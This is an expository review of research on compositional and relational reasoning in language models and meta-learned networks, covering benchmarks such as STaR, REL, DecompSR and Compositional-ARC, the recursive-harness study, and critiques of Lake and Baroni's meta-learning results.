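Each prompt included the full table of what follows from every pair of relations, so the models did not have to know or work out the rules. They had to reply with a single number that stood for a relation. The table below gives the percentage accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on 50 problems of each size. Guessing would score 12.5% on regions and about 8% on time periods.

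| Paths | Steps per path | Regions | Time periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90 | 78 |
| 2 | 5 | 68 | 56 |
| 2 | 9 | 48 | 44 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 34 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 8 | 44 | 36 |

With only 50 problems per size, chance can easily move a score by ten points, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The drop from 90% to 48% when a second path is added is much too large to be due to chance. The model could apply the table along one path of nine steps, but it often failed when it had to combine paths.

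A standard method, the algebraic closure algorithm, solves these problems efficiently. It keeps a list of possible relations for each pair of regions and removes those that the known facts rule out. The reasoning models instead tried to follow complete routes from the first region to the last. There can be very many routes because paths may split and rejoin. In one problem for which Khalid and colleagues print a model's reasoning, the 31 facts form 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 150 routes of nine steps. Working through each route separately takes 1,200 compositions, but solving each section before moving to the next takes only a small fraction of that. In the two open models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the share of routes written out fell exponentially as the number of routes grew.

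### The trivial-path shortcut

A model can solve some STaR problems by finding what Khalid and colleagues call a trivial path, which contains at most one relation other than "equals". That relation is the answer. For example, if A equals B, B equals C and C lies inside D, then A lies inside D. Since only one relation can hold between two regions, the model can ignore the other paths.

Models fine-tuned on tens of thousands of small STaR problems learned to use this shortcut. One sign is that they did about as well with four paths as with two, although four should be much harder. The scores for individual relations are even clearer evidence. On region problems with two paths of nine steps, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B got 46 of 100 right, and the answer to 36 of those 46 was "equals" or one of the two forms of "contains". It got every problem with one of these three answers right, but none of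 the 17 in which one region lay inside another without touching its edge.

o3-mini's accuracy on problems of this size was almost the same, at 48%, but its correct answers were spread over seven of the eight relations. Although it had not been trained on STaR, it also used trivial paths when it came across them. Otherwise it seems to have applied the table, with frequent mistakes. The fine-tuned model thus depended far more on a shortcut to reach a similar score.

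The problems are not unreasonably hard. Specialised neuro-symbolic models solve them almost perfectly, even though they have to learn the table from examples.

More recent language models are much better at composition, the single step on which STaR depends. The correct answers to QSTRBench's composition questions contain 7,844 possible relations in total. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort listed 7,706 of these and 245 wrong ones, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo listed only 1,507 of the correct ones. Most models tended to leave out correct relations, but five of the best six more often added wrong ones. Omissions are worse in a STaR problem because they can eliminate the right answer, while comparing paths may rule out an extra relation. However, Cohn and Blackwell did not test whether the models can combine several paths.

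### Facts that lie off the path

Some problems cannot be solved even by combining every path. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) describes a story in which John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. The rules are that schoolmates are under age and that under-age children live with their parents, so Mary must live in Rome. Eve is not on the path from Mary through John to Rome, but the fact that John goes to school with her is needed to show that he is under age.

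The stories may also be ambiguous. In one story, Bob might live in either Paris or Rome, and the solver has to rule out Paris because Bob is Mary's colleague and colleagues live in the same place. Specialised networks that do very well on CLUTRR struggled with this dataset, NoRA, because many are designed on the assumption that a single path gives the answer.

### REL: the number of items in a relation

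*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) varies a different kind of difficulty, which it calls relational complexity. This is the smallest number of separate items that a solver must consider together to apply a relation. For example, "father of" links two people, while a rule that makes one number the sum of eight others links nine numbers.

In the algebra puzzles, a model sees a grid of numbers and chooses the missing number from eight options, so guessing scores 12.5%. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2. The last three rows of the table use three-dimensional grids.

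| Rule | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stay the same or rise steadily | 1 or 2 | 91% even on 30 × 30 grids |
| Every row has the same numbers in a different order | Row length | Claude and Gemini at chance on 30 × 30 grids |
| The last number in a row is the sum of the others, sometimes with its sign reversed | Row length | GPT-5.2 at 21% on 9 × 9 grids, the others at chance |
| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
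| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each number is the remainder when the sum of its neighbours is divided by 7 | 6 | About 12% on grids of every size |

Models did better on larger grids when the complexity stayed fixed, presumably because larger grids contain more examples of the rule. So input length was not the main obstacle in those puzzles.

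It is less clear that the models failed because they had to consider many items at once. A solver can add up a row one number at a time, keeping only a running total. The paper applies the same reasoning to one of its chemistry tasks, in which a model decides whether up to 50 molecules all have the same formula. It assigns that task a complexity of only 2 because the model can compare the molecules with the shared formula one by one. By the same standard, the row sums would have a complexity of 2 once the solver knows the rule. The hard part may be discovering the rule, since a sum makes sense only when the solver considers the whole row.

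In the biology task, the models had to find species that share a stretch of genetic sequence without having inherited it from a recent common ancestor. Average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 such species to 1% with 25. A statistical analysis found that the number of species explained more of the variation than prompt length or any other factor measured. But an answer counted as correct only if it named every species and no others. If a model identified each species independently and equally well in both cases, a score of 35% on sets of 4 would lead to

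0.35^(25/4) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1% on sets of 25. The scoring rule alone could therefore produce a drop at least as steep as the one observed.

### DecompSR: one change at a time

STaR and REL each vary how complicated the relations are. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) keeps the relations simple and separately varies the number of steps, the vocabulary, the names and the order of the sentences.

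Each story describes a walk on a grid. For example, B is above A, C is to the right of B, D is below C, and E is below D. Where is E relative to A? A solver can place A at (0, 0) and then locate B at (0, 1), C at (1, 1), D at (1, 0) and E at (1, −1), so E is to the lower right of A. The same procedure works for any number of steps. The walk never visits a point twice, which prevents the loops that made some problems in an earlier dataset, StepGame, shorter than they appeared.

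The prompts contained five worked examples of up to ten steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on stories in ordinary English and on stories with invented words in place of the directions. There are eight possible answers.

| Steps | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, invented words | o4-mini, English | o4-mini, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 37 | 99 | 51 |
| 2 | 60 | 14 | 83 | 38 |
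| 5 | 29 | 14 | 65 | 34 |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 52 | 26 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on long stories, but their accuracy dropped significantly by 50 steps and approached chance at 100.

McPheat and colleagues treat the invented words as a test of systematicity. The prompt did not define these words, so the model had to work out their meanings by comparing the two versions of each example. One-step problems require no combination, so the scores of 37% and 51% on them are failures to learn the words. For o4-mini, the invented words roughly halved accuracy at every length. This suggests that it misunderstood the vocabulary about half the time and otherwise combined the steps about as well as in English.

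Replacing the letters with people's names or city names made little difference. Shuffling the sentences or adding irrelevant ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. Translating the stories into Hindi did little harm, but in Swedish o4-mini scored 30% on one-step problems and 7% on ten-step ones. Since 7% is worse than guessing, the cause is more likely to be missing answers or a consistent misreading of the Swedish text than a loss of reasoning ability.

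The researchers also had models translate each story into logical statements, which a solver then combined. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ten-step stories from 21% to about 90%, so the model could read individual sentences far better than it could combine them. On 100-step stories, GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell to about 20%, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only about 50%. A single mistranslated sentence is enough to make the answer wrong. Translating each sentence correctly 99.3% of the time would give an accuracy of 70% at 50 steps and 50% at 100, which matches o4-mini's results.

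### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets a whole problem of N steps right with probability

p^N

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted this formula to results on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a DeepSeek chat model. They did not include any models specialised in reasoning, which they call the study's main limitation.

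In one task, models keep track of seven variables as their values change. Claude was the most accurate, with an estimated p of 0.987, and got 55% of the 50-step problems right. In another task, models rotate and rearrange a 3 × 3 grid. The highest p there was 0.93.

The relational task was much harder. Ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and each new relation can imply others, as a friend's friend might count as a friend. Claude again did best, but it solved only 35% of the problems with 5 steps and 5% of those with 10. The fitted per-step accuracy, p = 0.863, would predict 48% and 23%, so a constant error rate does not describe this task well. One reason may be that one new alliance can change the relations between many of the 45 pairs of agents, whereas a step in the variable task is a single operation.

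Even the correct answers on the relational task were often lucky. Chapra and colleagues compared the models' written steps with the right ones and found a mistake in 56% of the cases where Claude's final answer was correct, compared with 8% on the variable task.

### Whether the answers fit

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (Sun et al., 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, on descriptions of families of 10, 20 or 40 people. For most questions, the model had to fill in a square table with a 1 or a 0 for every pair of people. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's 1s that are correct with the share of the true 1s it finds. A perfect score is 1, and any answer that was incomplete or had the wrong shape scored 0. A model may therefore fail on a large problem because its output runs out of space.

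| Question | Entries needed for 40 people | 10 people | 20 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a sister? | 40 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Who is whose grandson? | 1,600 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Who is whose aunt? | 1,600 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Who is whose paternal great-aunt? | 1,600 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 |

The scores of zero on problems with 40 people are weak evidence about the model's reasoning ability, because So and colleagues found that its reasoning had broken off or its table was incomplete. The model still did well on the one question that needs only 40 entries.

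Output length cannot explain the low scores on great-aunts in small families, because the questions about aunts needed tables of the same size. The answer key may partly explain them. The paper defines a "paternal great-aunt" as a sister of either grandfather, but in ordinary English the term includes the sister of a father's mother and excludes the sister of a mother's father. A model that used the ordinary meaning would lose marks.

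The other studies give mixed evidence on output limits:

- On STaR, o3-mini had a limit of 15,000 tokens and sometimes used them all without giving an answer, so its scores are somewhat too low. But a smaller open model wrote less, not more, as the number of paths grew, so it was not simply running out of space.
- In the REL study, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved accuracy by only two to three percentage points on two algebra tasks and hardly at all on chemistry. Even the higher limit is modest for a reasoning model, and the researchers acknowledge that limits on length made some answers invalid.
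- In QSTRBench, GPT-5.1 scored 22%, while GPT-5 before it and GPT-5.2 after it scored about 90%. GPT-5.1 had used an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. Its low score reflects a setting that made it answer almost immediately.

Format can also matter. On the relational task of the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all 20 problems that were 15 steps long. Making it restate every relation after each step did not help, and marking each agent's position with a numbered slot raised its accuracy only to 20%.

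### Delegating pieces to programs and sub-calls

Language models increasingly work inside a harness, a program that determines what text each call to the model contains and carries out the actions the model requests. A simple harness puts everything the model has read and done so far into the next prompt, so the prompts grow longer and less familiar to the model. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called the Recursive Language Model.

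The long input stays outside the prompt. The main model writes short programs that search the input or split it into pieces. A program can also call a language model on one piece, with a fresh prompt, and collect the results. Least-to-most prompting on SCAN also gave a model one small problem at a time, but people supplied examples of how to divide the commands. In this harness, the model learned how to divide the work through reinforcement learning.

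The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Inside the recursive harness, its scores on the long versions rose along with its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often improved faster on the short versions, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long ones.

The reason depends on the task. GraphWalks, in which a model follows links through a graph, is the closest of the six to a chain of relations. The model learned to write a short program that follows the links and works for a graph of any size. In OOLONG, a model has to classify a long list of short texts and answer questions about the totals. No simple program can do the classifying, so the harness passed small batches to the language model and a program combined the results. A longer list required more calls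 but did not make any call harder. A different harness, which could also delegate work, did worse on this task because the model had learned habits suited to short lists, such as reading a fixed part of the data.

Training on short tasks helped much less when the new tasks needed a different strategy. On eight harder benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score from 15.3 to 22.3, but raised the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's score only from 46.1 to 48.5. Qwen3.8-27B reached 58.5 after training on examples that the researchers designed around strategies for these benchmarks.

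The same study also tested composition directly. From the eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues selected 87 tasks that this last model solved 97.5% of the time, then combined them in random groups of four, where the model had to solve each task to receive the next. If the tasks were independent, it should have completed about 90% of the groups (0.975⁴), though selecting tasks by past success makes that estimate slightly too high. It completed 55.2%. When the researchers trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the whole harness, it completed 77.5%. When they only suggested this strategy in the prompt, it completed 47.2%.

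### Whether the model or the system composes

In the GraphWalks example, the network writes a program that expresses a general rule for following links, and an ordinary computer carries out the repeated steps. This resembles the hybrid that Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept, in which a symbolic system guarantees that the same operation applies every time. But the harness does not guarantee that the model will write the right program, and the harness that failed on longer OOLONG lists shows that a model can learn a narrow strategy in this setting too.

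The contributions of the model and the harness can be partly separated. Before special training, the recursive harness lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on the eight benchmarks from 22.6 to 15.3, but raised Qwen3.8-27B's from 30.5 to 46.1. The weaker model could not use the same tools well. Composition in these experiments is therefore an ability of the combined system, and depends on a model that can divide a problem.

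The whole system's performance matters to someone who needs reliable answers, but it doesn't show whether the network itself has learned a rule that it can apply at any length. That has to be tested without the harness, where scores on longer tasks lagged behind.

The harness also changes what counts as new. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to every call being "locally in-distribution", even when the whole task is unfamiliar. By this they mean that a model can be expected to handle the prompt, not that the prompt resembles known training examples. On OOLONG, they found that individual calls were about as accurate in long tasks as in short ones. This supports the claim that the calls stayed easy, but it cannot show how much the model had to generalise to answer them.

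## Networks trained to compose, compared with people

The networks in the SCAN experiments could learn to compose only as a by-product of learning one fixed set of commands. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network specifically to compose, by giving it a new miniature language to work out in every training example. The trained network combined new words about as well as people did and made similar mistakes, so they concluded that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Other researchers have since tested their networks on a wider range of questions and found much worse results.

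### A new grammar in every episode

The method is called meta-learning for compositionality. Each training example, or episode, has its own hidden grammar with seven invented words. Four of them stand for colours, and three are function words, which repeat or rearrange the colours around them. The network receives 14 study examples (phrases with their correct outputs) and a new phrase to translate. The same words mean something else in the next episode, so the network has to work out their meanings from the study examples instead of memorising them.

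Lake and Baroni trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes. The network receives the study examples and the new phrase together as one input. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network learns a new grammar only from its input, much as a large language model learns from worked examples in a prompt.

The grammar that Lake and Baroni also gave to people works like this:

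| Study example | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it. "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on its two sides, and the last example shows that it does so after "blicket" has been applied. Now take the new phrase "zup blicket lug kiki wif fep":

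1. "Kiki" divides the phrase into "zup blicket lug" and "wif fep".
2. "Zup blicket lug" gives YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.
3. "Wif fep" gives GREEN GREEN GREEN.
4. "Kiki" puts the second part first: GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW BLUE YELLOW.

"Zup" occurs in the study examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN's hardest test for the networks of 2018.

### How people did

Lake and Baroni recruited 30 people online and excluded five who were not paying attention. The other 25 learned the function words one at a time, then saw examples that combined them. The study examples stayed on the screen while people translated ten new phrases.

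People gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time on phrases whose outputs were longer than any in the study examples. Lake and Baroni left out answers from any stage in which a person could not reproduce the study examples after three attempts, so these figures describe people who had understood the examples.

Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. In 24.4% of them, people gave one colour for each word, as if "fep" were the name of a colour too. In 23.3% of the mistakes on phrases with "kiki", people kept the colours in the order of the words, for example by answering RED BLUE for "dax kiki lug".

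A second experiment suggests that these mistakes come from expectations people already have about language. Another 29 people guessed the outputs of seven phrases made of unknown words, without seeing any examples. Of these, 62% gave one colour per word throughout, 79% kept the colours in the order of the words, and 93% gave every phrase a different output.

### How closely the network matched them

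To make the network err as people do, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake in 20% of the training queries, a share they chose to match people's accuracy. Half of the replacements gave one colour per word, and the other half could swap the two sides of a function word.

The table compares people with the most systematic of ten training runs. The network's answers are random samples from the answers it considered probable.

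| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers with longer outputs | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One colour per word, as a share of all mistakes | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Order of words kept, as a share of mistakes with "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

When the network gave only its most probable answer, it got all ten phrases right. The close match in the first row comes largely from the training data, which contained wrong answers at about the human rate. The correlation of 0.79 between which phrases were hard for the network and which were hard for people is more informative, although it is based on only ten phrases.

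A symbolic model with the grammar built in, which made the same kinds of mistakes at random, predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The network clearly did better only in the guessing experiment, where it had been trained on other people's guesses. Human behaviour on the main task therefore doesn't favour a network over a symbolic system. The experiment does show that practice makes a large difference to an ordinary transformer. When Lake and Baroni trained the same architecture on the 14 study examples alone, it got none of the new phrases right in ten runs, even though they used the test answers to decide when to stop training.

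Trained with the same method on SCAN and COGS, the network scored 99.8% on SCAN with "jump" withheld and 99.1% on the lexical cases of COGS. To create episodes from these fixed datasets, a program shuffled the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. "Jump" therefore appeared with all the modifiers during training, though with changing meanings. This shuffling removes much of the difficulty that the split was meant to create, and it requires researchers to know which words can be swapped. The network scored zero on SCAN's length split and the structural cases of COGS, where shuffling words does not help.

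Lake and Baroni expect the method to work when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the new phrase is unlike the study examples in that episode. They do not expect it to work on new kinds of episodes. They also note that the network cannot produce an output symbol it has never encountered, that nobody has tested the method on the full complexity of natural language, and that children do not learn by practising thousands of small grammars.

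### New phrases in the same grammar

Ten phrases are a small sample of what the grammar allows. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the grammar and the study examples shown to people, but generated 100 other phrases at random. They used these phrases to test a network that Lake and Baroni had trained without the human-like mistakes and described as perfectly systematic. For each phrase, they tried every way of assigning the words to colours and functions. The network was always right on 51 phrases and always wrong on 25. On the other 24, its success depended on the assignment.

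The network could translate "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it was right for only 46% of the assignments. Accuracy was 62% when the word seen only by itself ("zup" in this example) meant green, but 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the study examples raised the average to 64%, but accuracy was still lowest for yellow, at 41%.

Some of these errors are less serious than others. When the study examples are in their original order, about a quarter of the answers would be right if "blicket" could take the whole of "zup kiki zup fep" as its second part. The study examples never use "blicket" this way, but a person might conceivably read the phrase like that. Another 30% of the answers fit no reading.

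Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. Every function word in training had produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less accurately towards the upper end, but not nine times or only once. The researchers then trained new networks without any rules that produced four colours. These networks had practised rules that produced three colours and five, but they could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, which a learner with a general idea of repetition would have been able to do.

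### Three levels of evidence

Hannah Willkomm, Tim Woydt and colleagues published a more extensive critique in November 2026, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a network composes:

1. Benchmark evidence is a high score on test items from the same source as the training items.
2. Behavioural evidence is continued success when an experimenter deliberately changes one aspect of the items, such as their length or the form of a rule.
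3. Grammar-level evidence would be an explicit grammar, recovered from the network's internal workings, that accounts for its answers.

The study covers the first two. Its own version of the transformer scored 95.2% on 2,000 new phrases from Lake and Baroni's 200 test grammars, and the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released scored between 95.2% and 96.4%. The original result therefore holds at the first level.

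Willkomm and colleagues next asked how new the test grammars were. A rule's form is what remains when its particular words and colours are removed. The form of the "blicket" rule, for example, is "first colour, second colour, first colour". Each grammar has three such rules. In 178 of the 200 test grammars, the three forms had already occurred together in some training grammar. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a new form. The training phrases were also mostly simple, with 69% having two to four words and 77% using at most one function word.

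A high score on this test therefore mainly shows that the network can attach new words and colours to structures it has practised. That is still an achievement, since the networks of 2018 failed at roughly the same task with "jump". But the score does not show whether the network infers a rule from the study examples or recognises which familiar pattern they fit.

### Longer phrases and altered rules

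As phrases grew from two words to eight, all lengths that occurred in training, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. At nine words, one more than the training limit, accuracy was 16.3%. When the researchers used the same grammars and study examples for every length, accuracy still dropped from 92.7% at three words to 67.1% at eight, so the fall within the training range was not due to harder grammars.

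People also did worse on CLUTRR's longer stories, so comparing phrases of equal length is more informative. Willkomm and colleagues taught the network a word that, like "kiki", swaps its two sides, and tested it on seven-word phrases. The network was right 74% to 78% of the time when one side was a single word, but only 36% to 51% when both sides were longer.

They also altered the rules themselves. The study examples showed the altered rules as often as the familiar ones. In the examples below, F stands for the function word.

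| Rule | Accuracy on new phrases |
|---|---|
| Two words give seven colours, in a pattern practised with this kind of function word | 96% |
| Two words give seven colours, in a pattern practised only with other kinds | 95% |
| F comes before the word it applies to | 45% |
| F applies to three words | 34% |
| F ignores the second word ("dax F wif" gives RED RED) | 31% |
| F changes nothing ("dax F" gives RED) | 6% |

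The network had no trouble with a new pairing of familiar components (second row), presumably because the study examples looked just like those of a rule it had practised. It had trouble when a rule broke a regularity that all the training grammars shared. With the rule that changes nothing (last row), it nearly always repeated the colour, since every function word in training had produced an output at least two colours long. It could not reproduce most of the study examples for that rule, so its failure there was partly a failure to copy. For the rules in the two rows above, it reproduced the study examples almost perfectly but still failed on new phrases.

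In a related test, "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW but appeared only inside longer phrases. In training, every colour word had stood for a single colour. The network often reproduced all 14 study examples, including those with "dax", but whenever it did, it gave only one colour for "dax" on its own.

Accuracy on new phrases fell to 2% when the researchers increased the number of study examples from 14 to 40, although more examples should help a learner that infers rules. This result is weaker evidence against rule inference than it appears, because the network could no longer repeat the study examples themselves. A prompt with 40 examples puts words at positions that did not occur in training, and the network probably failed for the same reason that transformers stopped too early on SCAN.

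### Both parts right, the whole wrong

The strongest test stays within the lengths and rule forms of the training grammars. It uses two function words, f and g. The word f swaps its two sides, and g joins its two sides in their original order. With the colours from the earlier example, the three queries could look like this:

| Query | Correct output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inner part: dax f wif g lug | GREEN BLUE RED | 100% |
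| Outer part: wif lug dax f zup | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 98.8% |
| Whole: dax f wif g lug f zup | YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED | 0% |

In the whole query, g joins "wif" and "lug", the first f moves "dax" behind them, and the second f moves "zup" to the front. The outer query starts from the correct result of the inner one, with the colours written as words, so it has the same answer as the whole query. Willkomm and colleagues tested the transformer on 5,000 such sets of queries. It answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of the sets but never answered the whole query correctly. In the mirror-image test, with two g's around an f, it answered both parts correctly every time and the whole query correctly in 2.6% of cases.

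Several simpler explanations fail. The study examples showed f and g separately and together, and the researchers checked that these examples allowed only one answer. The network reproduced all of the examples. It also correctly answered every query with three f's, so neither the length of the phrase nor the number of function words explains its errors.

In 80.5% of cases, the network reversed all four colours, as though g were another f. No grouping of the words gives that answer, because g always leaves GREEN somewhere before BLUE. The network trained without human-like mistakes also scored zero on the whole query, but in 54% of cases it gave the answer that would be right if g, not f, divided the phrase first, and in another 36% its answer fits some other grouping. This network seems to have distinguished f from g but applied them in the wrong order, although it ordered them correctly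 in queries with one f and one g.

If the network had inferred a rule for each word, it would only need to apply those rules in turn to answer the whole query. The results look more like those of a learner that fits new words into structures it has practised. They are also consistent with the coverage principle, which holds that transformers generalise mainly by swapping fragments they have seen in the same contexts.

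However, the network had to answer in one step, without writing down the inner result. If it could have written that down, only the outer query would have remained, which it nearly always got right. The failure resembles that of language models that can state two facts separately but cannot combine them without a chain of thought. Writing out steps would not solve the whole problem, because the researchers, not the network, decided how to divide the phrase.

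### What Lake and Baroni could reply

One reply is that Lake and Baroni never claimed the network would succeed outside its training distribution. This would explain the collapse at nine words and the failures on words that repeat a colour once or nine times, on the altered rules and on the two-colour "dax". Willkomm and colleagues think it does not explain the contrast between the results on the new pairings and those on the altered rules. But the altered rules are also outside the training distribution, so on Lake and Baroni's account the network should fail on them. The contrast is better evidence of how the network succeeds than evidence that it failed where it should have succeeded.

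The reply does not apply to the other results, because they all occur within the training range. These are the decline from two words to eight, the effect of how a phrase divides around its function word, the failure to combine f and g, and the 25 phrases that Goodale and Mascarenhas found the network always got wrong. A defender could still say that queries with three function words were rare in training. But if the method works only on combinations the network has practised often, it falls far short of giving the network the ability to handle new ones.

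Another possible reply is that the claim was about human-like systematicity, and people made mistakes on a fifth of the phrases. Nobody has tested people on the new phrases from either critique. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their study does not refute the comparison with people, while Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network. People may well do worse on long phrases. It is harder to believe that someone who solved both parts of a problem 99% of the time would get the whole wrong every time, or would do much worse because a new word meant yellow. An experiment with the existing materials could settle this.

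Neither reply gives the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, and a single successful network would not give it either. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), a forerunner of the November critique, argues that a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Meta-learning for compositionality is a candidate for such a method, so failures within its training range count against it.

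General training on text did not provide the ability either, at least in 2023. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that in Lake and Baroni's supplementary tests, GPT-4 scored 58% on the task people had done.

### Combining spatial transformations

The same kind of practice works outside language. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the phrases with coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid. The task takes its format from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of grid puzzles.

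Each episode has three hidden rules. One applies to objects of a certain shape, one to objects of a certain colour, and one to any object that shares the grid with a particular second object. In one episode, the shape rule rotates the object clockwise, the colour rule moves it one cell to the right, and the neighbour rule extends it to the left. The 12 study examples show each rule alone twice and each pair of rules together twice. All three rules apply to the query object, so it has to be rotated, moved and extended.

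The five types of transformation (moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring) give ten possible sets of three. The researchers trained a transformer with 5.7 million weights on eight sets and tested it on the other two. They compared it with three general language models and with the winner of the 2024 ARC Prize, a model with 8 billion weights that specialises in such puzzles. The table shows the percentage of grids with every cell correct. In the easier version of the task, the study examples show all three rules acting together.

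| Model | All three rules shown together | Only single rules and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on episodes | 99.9 | 78.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| ARC Prize winner | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| ARC Prize winner, after training on the study examples | – | 78.2 |

The small network averaged 86.7% over four different divisions of the sets, so its score was not a lucky result of which sets the researchers withheld.

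The comparison with the language models is stronger evidence about the effects of training than about the models themselves. The small network had trained on about 83,000 episodes from the same generator, whereas the language models had only a prompt with 12 examples. The prompt also asked for only the final grid, which kept GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash from writing out any steps. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. The ARC Prize winner caught up with the small network once it could train on the study examples of the test episodes.

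Even so, the general models' scores in the last column are strikingly low, given that o3-mini solved most of the problems when shown all three rules acting together. In 31% of its errors on the harder task, it applied just one of the three rules.

The small network also needed practice on changing rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a similar network on 1,260 examples of single rules and combinations, all from one fixed set of rules. It learned its training examples almost perfectly but got none of the new combinations right, in a test of only 20 items.

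The withheld combinations were only partly new to the network. Each pair of transformation types belongs to three of the ten sets, and the researchers withheld only two sets, so the network had trained on every pair as part of some larger combination. The study examples then included the relevant pairs again.

The network relied heavily on those pairs. Removing the single rules from the study examples lowered average accuracy from 86.7% to 75.3%, while removing the pairs instead lowered it to 21.0%, with large differences between the four divisions. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that a combination of three is harder to build from single rules than from pairs. Willkomm and colleagues see the same dependence on practised combinations that they found with f and g.

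Without the pairs, any learner may also have lacked information it needed. An object that rotates and then extends to the left can end up with a different shape from one that extends first, and neither rule alone shows the order. If the order is the same in every episode, the network could have learned it in training, and its failure without the pairs would be a failure to compose, but if the order varies, even a perfect rule learner would have to guess.

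## Training coverage, scale and internal structure as predictors of success

In many of these experiments, networks did best on new problems made of pieces they had been trained on. If this pattern is general, researchers should be able to predict which new problems a model will solve by comparing them with its training data. Several groups have tried this since 2023. Others have looked for predictors in a network's size or internal representations.

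### Counting familiar sub-graphs

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, drew each problem as a graph of its steps. Take 7 × 49:

1. 7 × 9 = 63, so write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28.
3. 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343.

Each value is a point in the graph, and arrows lead to it from the values that produced it. The sub-graph behind 34 contains every value used to compute it: the digits 7, 4 and 9 and the values 63, 6 and 28.

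Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 41,000 logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and 142,000 lists from which the model had to pick the numbers with the highest sum without picking two neighbours. The model was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, even after training on fully written-out solutions. On multiplication, they continued training for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, but saw no grokking (delayed generalisation after prolonged training).

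To explain the model's correct answers, Dziri and colleagues took its written solutions and counted how often the sub-graph of computations leading to each value had appeared in training. On multiplication and the list problems, these sub-graphs were significantly more common in training when the final answer was right. They concluded that the model matches familiar sub-graphs instead of applying a general procedure.

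The correlation between accuracy and how often sub-graphs appear in training does not alone rule out a learned rule. Common sub-graphs may also be easier, for example because they involve smaller numbers or fewer carries, so a model that has learned the rule but makes occasional errors would also do better on them. The counts are also biased because they use the model's own graph. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 62, neither that step nor any calculation that uses its result will match the training data, where all the solutions are correct. Wrong answers therefore tend to get low counts whatever caused the mistake. Counting the sub-graphs of the correct solution would avoid this.

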